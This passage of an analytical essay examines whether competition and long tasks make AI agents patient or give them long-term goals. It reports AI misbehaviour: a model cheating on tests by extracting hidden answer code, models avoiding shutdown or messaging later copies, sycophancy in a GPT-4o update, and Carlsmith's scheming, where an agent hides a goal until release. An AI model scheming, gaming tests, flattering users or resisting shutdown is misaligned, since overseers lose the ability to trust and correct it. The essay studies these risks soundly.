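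However, the results may not be independent if all 1,000 agents run on the same model. In the extreme case, they would all make the same good or bad purchase each time, and 1,000 agents would be no safer than one. The owner's wealth would then shrink by about 11 per cent a round on a typical path, and she would need to hold back five sixths of her money herself.

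## When competition rewards quick returns

An agent can invest its savings as well as hold them in reserve. Suppose it can spend $100 today on a project that returns $300 after 24 months, such as a collection of worked examples that will let it take on harder jobs. The project earns about 73 per cent a year, which should satisfy all but the most impatient agents. But an agent in a competitive market may not have $100 to spare, or its owner may replace it before the money arrives. The agent may also misjudge how much the project will return, or depend on customers who look only at this week's results.

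### Projects an agent can't afford

An agent with $90 in its account can't pay for a $100 project, however patient it is. An agent with $500 can, but the smaller reserve makes it less likely to survive a run of bad days. If the earlier agent, which makes $10 a day on average and pays its owner $6, spends $100 of its $500, its chance of ever running out of money rises from about 8 per cent to 14 per cent, ignoring the $300 it may receive later. If it started with $1,000, the same expense would raise that chance from 0.7 per cent to 1.1 per cent. Rich agents can therefore take on long-term projects that would be reckless for poor ones, even if both are equally patient.

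If the agent could borrow the $100 at 20 per cent a year, it would owe $144 after two years and keep the other $156. But a lender who wants to earn 20 per cent a year on average has to allow for agents that never repay. The project brings in only $300, so if the agent has less than a 48 per cent chance of lasting two years, no interest rate would make up for the risk. The lender also has little to seize, because the agent's owner can empty its wallet or switch it off.

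Companies can raise money for slow projects more easily, because investors will buy a share of profits that may be many years away. As Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) note in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Uber lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023. An agent's owner can fund a slow project on a small scale by paying the $100 or guaranteeing the loan. A client who wants the result badly enough can also pay in advance.

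### Replacement before the money arrives

Suppose the agent does have the $100, but each month there is a 5 per cent chance that its owner will switch to another agent, and the project earns nothing without the agent that started it. The expected return is then

300 × 0.95²⁴ ≈ $88

which is less than the project costs. If the monthly chance is 2 per cent, the expected return is about $185, and the project breaks even at roughly 4.5 per cent. For this decision, a 5 per cent risk of replacement has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.95 a month. A perfectly patient agent that wanted to maximise its own earnings would turn the project down.

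The best AI model rarely stays the best for long. Epoch AI tracked which model had the highest score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. If models were withdrawn when they lost the lead, and each leading model had a 50% chance of losing it every seven weeks, the expected return on the $300 project would be about one cent.

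However, a model can stay in use long after it falls behind. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT from May 2024 to February 2026, apart from a few days in August 2025. At least five other models led Epoch's index during those 21 months. Even so, a 24-month project started at GPT-4o's launch would not have produced its return until three months after the model left ChatGPT.

Some changes of leader also hardly matter to customers. GPT-5's lead ended after 61 days, when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.48 on the index against GPT-5's 150.00. That difference is far too small to show which model is better. OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-pro also lost the lead to newer OpenAI models. Epoch counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, and says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

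A project that depends on having the best model has less time to pay off when competitors catch up quickly. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models of early 2026 were only about four months behind the best closed ones. A developer that charges extra for a new ability may therefore have only a few months before customers can download something similar.

Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI took in about $6 billion during the four months when GPT-5 was its main model and spent about $4 billion on inference, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion. They also estimate that salaries, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that profit, and that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. GPT-5 therefore seems to have been replaced as the main model well before it could recoup its development costs.

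But the estimate is rough, because the revenue comes from all of OpenAI's products, including GPT-4o, and it's hard to say how much research belongs to a single model. Some of the $5 billion probably helped with later models too. For example, if researchers found a cheaper way to train GPT-5, they could use it for the next model.

A developer can therefore profit from a project that would be a bad investment for any one model. Suppose the worked examples are just as useful to the next model, and the developer has a 0.5 per cent chance each month of going out of business. The $300 is then worth about $266 to the developer, even if the developer replaces the model twice before the money arrives. A market that favours quick returns for individual agents can therefore still favour patience in the companies that own them.

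Long contracts and staged payments both protect agents against replacement. If a client paid the same $300 in 24 monthly instalments of $12.50, the expected return with a 5 per cent monthly risk of replacement would rise from $88 to $168. The owner could also give the project to the agent's successor. An agent whose goal was to make money for its owner would then have no reason to care whether it or its successor finished the work.

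### How poor forecasts resemble impatience

An agent with enough money and a secure job may still turn the project down because it can't tell how well the project will do. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2017) show that such an agent can behave as if it discounted the future, even if it cares about next year as much as today.

In their model, the agent estimates a project's outcome by imagining it. The estimate is right on average but includes random error, which tends to be larger for outcomes further in the future. The agent also knows how similar projects usually turn out. A sensible agent combines the two, and gives more weight to the usual result when its own estimate is less reliable.

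Suppose the usual result is zero, because good and bad projects cancel out, and the variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay. On average, the agent then estimates a payoff of u after t months as D(t) × u, where

D(t) = 1/(1 + αt)

Here α is the variance of the error for a payoff one month away, divided by the variance of payoffs among similar projects. If α is 0.1, the agent will on average value $300 in 24 months at $300/3.4, or about $88. An economist who didn't know about the errors and fitted a discount function to the agent's choices would get D(t), even though the agent has no preference for earlier payoffs.

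Better forecasts lengthen the agent's effective horizon. If the agent averages several independent simulations of the project, the variance of its forecast error is inversely proportional to the number of simulations.

| Simulations | α per month | Average estimate of $300 in 24 months | Longest delay at which the estimate covers the $100 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | $88 | 20 months |
| 4 | 0.025 | $188 | 80 months |
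| 10 | 0.01 | $242 | 200 months |

With four simulations instead of one, a typical agent accepts the project, even though its preferences haven't changed. Patience and good forecasting may therefore be correlated. A market that rewarded accurate forecasts could fill up with agents that seemed more patient, which would support Hanson's prediction that far-sighted competitors will eventually win.

However, each simulation costs money. In a market that rewards low token use, agents that think less about the future could have an advantage, much as agents that skipped their working did in the arithmetic market. Simulations that all run on the same model may also share some errors, which averaging doesn't remove. If half the variance in the example came from shared errors, the average estimate would stay below about $136 however many simulations the agent ran.

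Poor forecasts can also make an agent too willing to wait. Suppose projects of this kind usually return $200, but this one will return only $50. An agent with an α of 0.1 will on average expect about $156, spend $100 and lose half of it. Gabaix and Laibson call this "anti-discounting", because the payoff looks larger the further away it is. They argue that the usual result will often be close to zero, for instance because even a pleasant event means giving up the chance to do something else. But in an industry where most recent projects have done very well, agents with poor forecasts might invest too much in the distant future.

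If the theory is right, researchers can tell poor forecasting from true impatience by making forecasting easier and seeing whether the choices change. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys chose between earlier and later rewards on a computer. In an abstract task, the monkeys behaved as if they discounted rewards by 10 per cent a second. When the same delays were part of a foraging task, they showed very little discounting. People also choose more patiently when they have more time to think. A researcher could make forecasting easier for an AI agent by paying for more simulations. If the agent still turned the project down when its forecasts were good, it would probably be impatient.

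Experience with similar projects improves forecasts, so good records of how past projects turned out could make a market's agents act more patiently. A contract can also remove much of the need to forecast what a project will be worth, as when a reliable client has promised to pay $300 in two years for the finished work.

### When customers and investors judge too soon

Even a very good forecaster has little reason to invest if customers judge its work long before the investment pays off. Something like this happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company scores answers in several ways and trains its models to produce answers that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on ChatGPT users'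 thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A user can click within seconds of reading advice to quit a job, but may need a year to find out whether it was good advice.

The GPT-4o update did well in most of OpenAI's tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the update. The rollout began on a Thursday. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and on Monday it started restoring the earlier version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

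We can't tell how much of the problem came from the clicks. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it thought the changes together might have weakened the main score that limited sycophancy. OpenAI could correct the mistake within days because the flattery was obvious. An update that gave slightly worse advice slightly more pleasantly might have stayed in use.

Later experiments suggest that users do reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9 per cent higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, although the flattery could harm their judgement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic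 AI, others did so with a neutral one or one that challenged them, and a control group used no AI.

People who talked to the sycophantic AI found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people who talked to the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their offline social lives, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

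The loss of 0.19 points is small, and the 500 people chose after only short conversations. They might have chosen differently after three weeks, though people in the three-week study felt more and more understood by the sycophantic AI. A developer that measured only approval could extend its tests from a day to three weeks and still choose the sycophantic version. To discover the harm, it would also have to ask users about their friends and families.

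Investors can put similar pressure on companies by judging them on each quarter's earnings. The economist Jeremy Stein modelled this in 1989. Suppose a manager can add $1 to this year's earnings by giving up $1.50 next year, and investors can see only the earnings. Investors know that managers do this, so they assume every company's earnings are slightly inflated. A manager who refuses therefore makes her company look worse than it is. As a result, all the managers sacrifice future earnings, even though investors aren't misled.

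Many managers say they would make this kind of sacrifice. *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports a survey of about 400 financial executives, 78 per cent of whom said they would give up some of their company's value to keep its earnings smooth. In an earlier version of the paper, 55 per cent said they would avoid starting a very profitable project if it made them miss the current quarter's earnings target. Only about a tenth of the executives who received the survey answered, and people may not do what they say they would. The sacrifices they would make to meet expectations were also small or moderate. Most thought they were choosing the lesser evil, because investors can react very badly to a missed target.

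*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, by Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, compared American companies listed on the stock market with similar private ones. The listed companies invested much less and responded less when investment opportunities improved, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. The private company data covered around 300,000 company-years between 2001 and 2011, according to Asker and Ljungqvist's summary, *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*.

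The comparison assumes that private companies with few owners face less pressure for quick results. If some private owners invest too much because nobody stops them, part of the investment gap would reflect their mistakes rather than short-termism in listed companies. This explains the difference between industries less well, since private owners who overinvest have no obvious reason to be concentrated in industries where share prices are most sensitive to earnings.

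There is also evidence that investors can be patient. The economist Steven Kaplan has pointed out that critics have accused American companies of short-termism for decades, and that if they were right, profits should have suffered by now, yet profits have remained high. Investors also funded Uber through its long run of losses. Managers may do best to invest in a distant project that excites investors and cut one that investors have never heard of, such as better testing of a model that already sells well.

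Companies can partly correct for early judgements by giving them less weight. OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users like the model. Reputation also helps if customers share their experiences after the results arrive, because an agent that pleases people only at first would then find it harder to win new customers.

Customers can also delay part of the payment. Take the wholesaler whose invoice agent saves its seller 10 per cent of the price by guessing. If the wholesaler holds back 20 per cent until a year-end audit, and pays it only if all the matches are real, guessing will lose the seller money as long as the audit has more than an even chance of catching it. But an honest seller also has to wait for that 20 per cent. If its costs are 90 per cent of the price, it will have to cover a tenth of the price itself until the audit, and it might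 have to turn the contract down if it has no savings or credit.

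## Whether long tasks produce long-term objectives

An agent that must wait for a year-end audit to collect a fifth of its fee needs savings and perhaps some patience, but it doesn't need to care about what happens after the audit. Some researchers still expect demand for longer jobs to lead to AI systems with objectives about the distant future. This would require buyers to pay for systems that finish long tasks, developers to train systems on such tasks, and the training to produce goals that extend beyond the tasks.

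### How long the tasks have become

The non-profit METR measures task horizons by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and giving the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time people took. The model's 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is one half. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later.

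METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. If that continued, horizons would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months.

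The horizon lengths are much less certain than the trend. Cotra gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, partly because METR's tests at the time included few very long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could really be anything from 17 to 92 hours.

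A 40-hour horizon also refers to tasks that take people 40 hours, not to how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people, so an agent might finish such a task in eight hours.

An AI agent's time horizon can grow simply because the agent makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a task has 40 one-hour steps, and every step has to go right. An agent that succeeds at each step 98.3 per cent of the time has an even chance of finishing. If its failure rate per step halves, it has an even chance of finishing 80 steps, so its horizon has doubled without any change in its goals. Real failures are less evenly spread across tasks. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

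Agents do much worse on everyday work than METR's figures might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for those of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools, while estimates based on METR's tests are 33 times as long. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and METR times people who are new to the project, who work more slowly than insiders.

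Demand for agents is strong. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, at list prices, up 62 per cent from September. The median researcher also said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's staff to keep their agents for three months. However, they were using their own employer's product, and that usage could have consisted of many short tasks. The figures are therefore stronger evidence that people want agents than that they will pay extra for long tasks.

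### Agents or services

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argues that competition will favour AI systems that act over systems that only advise. If an AI tool drafts 200 replies to customers a day and a person spends two minutes approving each, the approvals take almost seven hours, so an agent that sends the replies itself saves nearly a day's wages. Gwern also argues that agents will be better at thinking, because they can choose what to look up, which calculations to run and which experiments to try.

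Under both arguments, buyers have a reason to let a system choose its own actions. But an agent could make every decision in a project for a week and still have a goal that lasts only that week.

Drexler thinks long projects may not need long-lived agents. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes an economy of AI services, each of which does a bounded task with bounded resources. A hospital may take ten years to plan and build, but one service can survey the site, another can draw up plans and a third can check them for errors. Each stops when it delivers its result. People supply the project's overall purpose by deciding they want a hospital and choosing among the designs.

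Dividing up the work costs money, though. Suppose a person who earns $60 an hour spends 15 minutes checking each of 40 pieces of a project. The checks cost $600, compared with $60 for a one-hour check at the end. If they lower the project's chance of failure from 50 to 20 per cent, they are worth the extra $540 when failure costs more than $1,800. If better agents fail only 5 per cent of the time and the checks lower this to 2 per cent, failure has to cost more than $18,000 for the checks to be worthwhile. Drexler's arrangement therefore suits projects where agents are unreliable or mistakes are very expensive, and buyers will have less reason to pay for it as agents improve.

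The two approaches currently coexist. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79 per cent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent of those that involve launching them. A research team can delegate the monitoring and keep most of the decisions for itself.

Drexler's division of labour doesn't rule out long-term objectives either. Somebody could replace the people who commissioned the hospital with a program that assigns work to the services and keeps the overall purpose in a file. An owner who wants a forest to be standing in 2100 can likewise write that into her agent's instructions without training it on long tasks, and she can delete the instruction if she changes her mind. A conservation trust might want such an agent, but most buyers have no use for one.

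### What developers can train for

Developers teach models to carry out long tasks partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training adjusts its weights to favour whatever earned a high score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. In METR's November tests, for example, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

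Having to wait a long time for results is a serious obstacle to training AI systems for the distant future. Suppose a developer needs 1,000 attempts at a task and can run 100 at a time. The training takes a little over three days if each attempt takes eight hours, but 20 years if the developer has to wait two years to find out how each attempt turned out.

Simulations let developers train agents on long-term results without waiting for them. An agent trained on a simulated business such as Vending-Bench could learn to spend money in January to increase profits in December. But it would learn how the simulator works, and a simulation of 2050 would be only as accurate as its designer's guesses. Developers can therefore reward results a few days away, or further away in a simulation, but they can't reward a model for what actually happens in 2100. A model with a goal about 2100 would have to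 get it from its instructions or by generalising from what it learned over shorter periods.

### Goals that outlast their training

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that capable models are likely to learn "broadly scoped" goals, which apply over long periods, on large scales or in situations unlike any in training. A model that learns to make money in thousands of tasks may learn a general concept of making money that has no time limit.

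Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) makes the question more precise by distinguishing goals within a training episode from goals beyond it. He defines an episode as the period whose results training directly rewards or penalises.

Suppose a developer trains agents to run simulated shops and scores each agent on its bank balance on day 30. One agent's learned objective might be a large balance on day 30, while another's might be a large balance for as long as possible.

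| Offer | Wants a large balance on day 30 | Wants a large balance for ever |
|---|---|---|
| On day 5: pay $100, receive $300 on day 20 | accepts | accepts |
| On day 28: pay $100, receive $300 on day 40 | declines | accepts, and its score falls by $100 |

The offer on day 28 makes the two agents' scores differ, which lets training correct one of them. If the simulated shops never receive offers like this, both agents get the same scores, so the scores favour neither goal. Making the episodes longer doesn't solve this on its own, because a developer using 300-day episodes would still need to include offers that pay out after day 300.

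The test can also fail if the agent understands the test's purpose. An agent that wanted to make money indefinitely, and realised that training would change this goal if it accepted the offer, might decline and wait until after its release to pursue the goal. Carlsmith calls this scheming, and gave it a probability of about 25 per cent if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed systems capable of it.

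What an agent learns may depend on whether it knows when the episode will end. Suppose a simulation has a 1 per cent chance of stopping each day. An agent trained in it should learn to treat money 30 days away as worth about 74 per cent of money today, since there is a 26 per cent chance that the simulation will stop before the money arrives. It would pay $100 now for $300 later if the wait was no longer than about 109 days. Such an agent would discount the future by a factor of 0.99 a day, and a risk of replacement would have the same effect. It would not value money equally however late it arrived.

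There is good evidence that training on one task can change a model's behaviour elsewhere. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites an experiment in which a language model trained to write code with security flaws also suggested that a user with marital problems hire an assassin. Hadfield and Koh compare the difficulty of specifying rewards to that of writing contracts, which can never cover every situation, and conclude that we can't be sure what AI agents are optimising. The experiment makes unexpected goals more plausible but doesn't show whether they would concern the distant future.

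Some evidence suggests that a model's goals may not extend beyond the test. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. An agent that cared only about its score would do this, and would have no reason to care what happened after the test.

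In other safety tests, models have tried to avoid being switched off or to leave messages for later copies of themselves. An agent whose only objective is to finish its current task also needs to stay on until the task is done, so avoiding shutdown isn't strong evidence of a long-term objective. Messages to later copies are harder to explain this way. But human writing includes many stories about machines that do such things, and a model trained on it may be imitating them.

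### Patience without a long-term objective

Buyers can have good commercial reasons to want a patient agent. Hadfield and Koh discuss one from the theory of bargaining, where people often benefit from sending a representative who is less desperate for a deal than they are. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two parties take turns to propose how to split a sum of money, and each delay makes the sum worth less to them. If δ₁ is the discount factor of whoever makes the first offer and δ₂ is the other party's, the first party's share is

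(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

Suppose two companies send agents to divide £100. If both agents have a discount factor of 0.9 per round, the one that makes the first offer gets about £53. If its owner replaces it with an agent whose discount factor is 0.99, and the other side knows this, it gets about £92. The other company now has a strong reason to buy a more patient agent too, and once both agents have a factor of 0.99, each side gets about £50.

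In this way, competition could make every bargaining agent more patient, with hardly any lasting benefit to their owners. But this patience applies to the negotiation. An agent may be willing to haggle for a month over a delivery contract and have no preference about what happens after both sides sign it.

Tests of language models' patience have given mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?* (2024), Goli and Singh offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choices between smaller payments soon and larger ones later. Both models were less patient than people, but they were more patient in German and Mandarin, which mark the future tense less strictly than English, than they were in English. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o discounted the future hyperbolically, meaning that a payment's value falls quickly at first as the delay grows, then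 more and more slowly.

People also tend to discount hyperbolically, so GPT-4o may have learned the pattern from human writing. Gabaix and Laibson derive a curve of the same shape from poor forecasts. Hadfield and Koh mention other research that questions whether language models have stable preferences, which fits the way Gemini's patience changed with its prompt.

All of these models are also older than the systems that can do a week's work, and none of the tests compared training on short tasks with training on long ones. A better experiment would train one copy of a model on one-hour tasks and another on 40-hour tasks, then offer both the same choices, including some whose results arrive only after the task ends. No experiment published by late 2026 seems to have done this. Without it, we can't tell whether longer tasks make models more patient, give them goals beyond the task, or only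 make them better at long tasks.

### Altruists who can wait

If some AI systems do acquire long-term objectives, markets may not distinguish between those objectives. An agent that aims to cure malaria by 2100 and one that aims to own as much as possible by then both need money. Both have reason to please their customers, save their earnings and avoid being shut down, so their financial accounts might look the same for 70 years.

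In his blog post *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano (2013) makes the optimistic argument that natural selection favours patience but is otherwise neutral between sets of values, whereas many people assume it favours self-interest. He reasons that anyone who cares about the future, for whatever reason, has an incentive to survive, gather resources and keep rivals from taking over. An altruist who understood this would not let selfish competitors expand unopposed.

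Christiano explains why history looks so different. Animals can't reason backwards from a distant goal, so evolution had to give them direct drives to eat, fight and reproduce. People can plan, but they can't copy their values exactly into their children, and a charitable foundation gradually takes on the values of the staff it hires. He expects these limits to weaken if people build machines that can plan well and control what their successors value.

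His argument contradicts Hendrycks less directly than it seems to. Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behaviour that helps a system to spread, so even an altruistic agent that earns, saves and copies itself counts as selfish until it spends its money on others. Both writers could be right about which behaviour spreads, but they disagree about what the successful systems would do with their resources afterwards.

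The argument is weak on when altruists will spend their money. An altruist that helps people along the way falls behind one that keeps waiting, just as the agent that spent money on its forest every year fell behind the one that only reinvested. The richest altruists at any time will therefore tend to be those that have helped the fewest people. If selection favours patience, altruists may end up with most of the money but never reach a good time to spend it.

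Honesty can also cost an altruist money. Suppose an honest agent earns 5 per cent a year, while a rival earns 5.5 per cent by cheating customers who rarely notice. If both start with the same amount, the rival will have 61 per cent more after a century. An altruist could keep up by cheating too, but that would be hard to reconcile with its altruism.

Exact copying may be less reliable than Christiano's argument requires. An owner can copy an agent's instructions word for word, but a new model may interpret them differently, as new staff might with a foundation's charter. Suppose an agent switches to a newer model three times a year, and each switch has a 2 per cent chance of changing its objective significantly. The original objective would have about a 22 per cent chance of lasting 25 years and about a 1 per cent chance of lasting until 2100.

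Patience also helps agents whose long-term goals are terrible. A zealot can save as carefully as a philanthropist, and may act faster, since a thoughtful altruist is often unsure what would help. Christiano is less worried about this because he thinks most people's preferences about the distant future are fairly decent. But his claim is about people, and what AI systems would want depends on how developers train them and what owners tell them to do.

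The argument also works only if the altruist can keep and control its own savings, which few AI systems can do. Patience is only one part of the survival index, so an altruist with poor forecasts could still lose to a selfish agent with good ones. Christiano argues convincingly that competition need not eliminate altruism, but gives a much weaker reason to expect altruists to win.

### The cost of a separate objective

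Competition puts pressure on agents that pursue their own objectives, because customers pay only for the work they order. Suppose an agent earns $60 a day from 30 jobs and spends $57. If it devotes 3 per cent of its working time to a private objective, and so completes 3 per cent fewer jobs at the same cost, its profit falls from $3 to $1.20 a day. At 5 per cent, it breaks even.

Even thinking about a separate objective costs money. If the agent's reasoning about the future adds 5 per cent to its $38 daily inference bill, it loses $1.90 of its $3 profit. Carlsmith similarly argues that the extra reasoning scheming requires could put a model at a disadvantage in training. This disadvantage shrinks as reasoning becomes cheaper, though in a competitive market the profit margin may shrink too.

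Buyers may accept these costs if they can't see them. Ely and Szentes show that a small waste that buyers can't detect may even spread if it pays for more machines of the same kind. But an agent with an objective about a forest loses the money it diverts to the forest, because that money doesn't pay for more agents.

An agent that postpones acting on its objective avoids nearly all of these costs. If it plans to do nothing about the forest until 2099 and rarely thinks about it before then, it can work as hard and charge as little as an agent with no such plan. Economic selection would remove agents that act on private objectives early but have little effect on those that wait. How common those agents became would depend mostly on how often training produced them.

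Long-term objectives could also become more common if they were correlated with something buyers want. For example, the training that makes an agent persist through a difficult week-long job might also make it more likely to have goals with no end date. Buyers who paid for persistence would then spread such goals by accident, as the token market spread wrong answers. The correlation could also be zero, or it could be negative if, for instance, agents with goals beyond the task were more easily distracted from it.

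A buyer can test for a hidden objective by giving an agent a chance to act on it. The wholesaler could run a trial month in which its invoice agent could set aside a little money in an account that opens only after the contract ends. An agent with no goal beyond the contract has no reason to do this, while one that is saving for 2100 might. If the second agent recognises the trial, it can decline and wait for a real opportunity. The wholesaler would learn more by hiding a few such opportunities in ordinary work, at times the agent can't predict.
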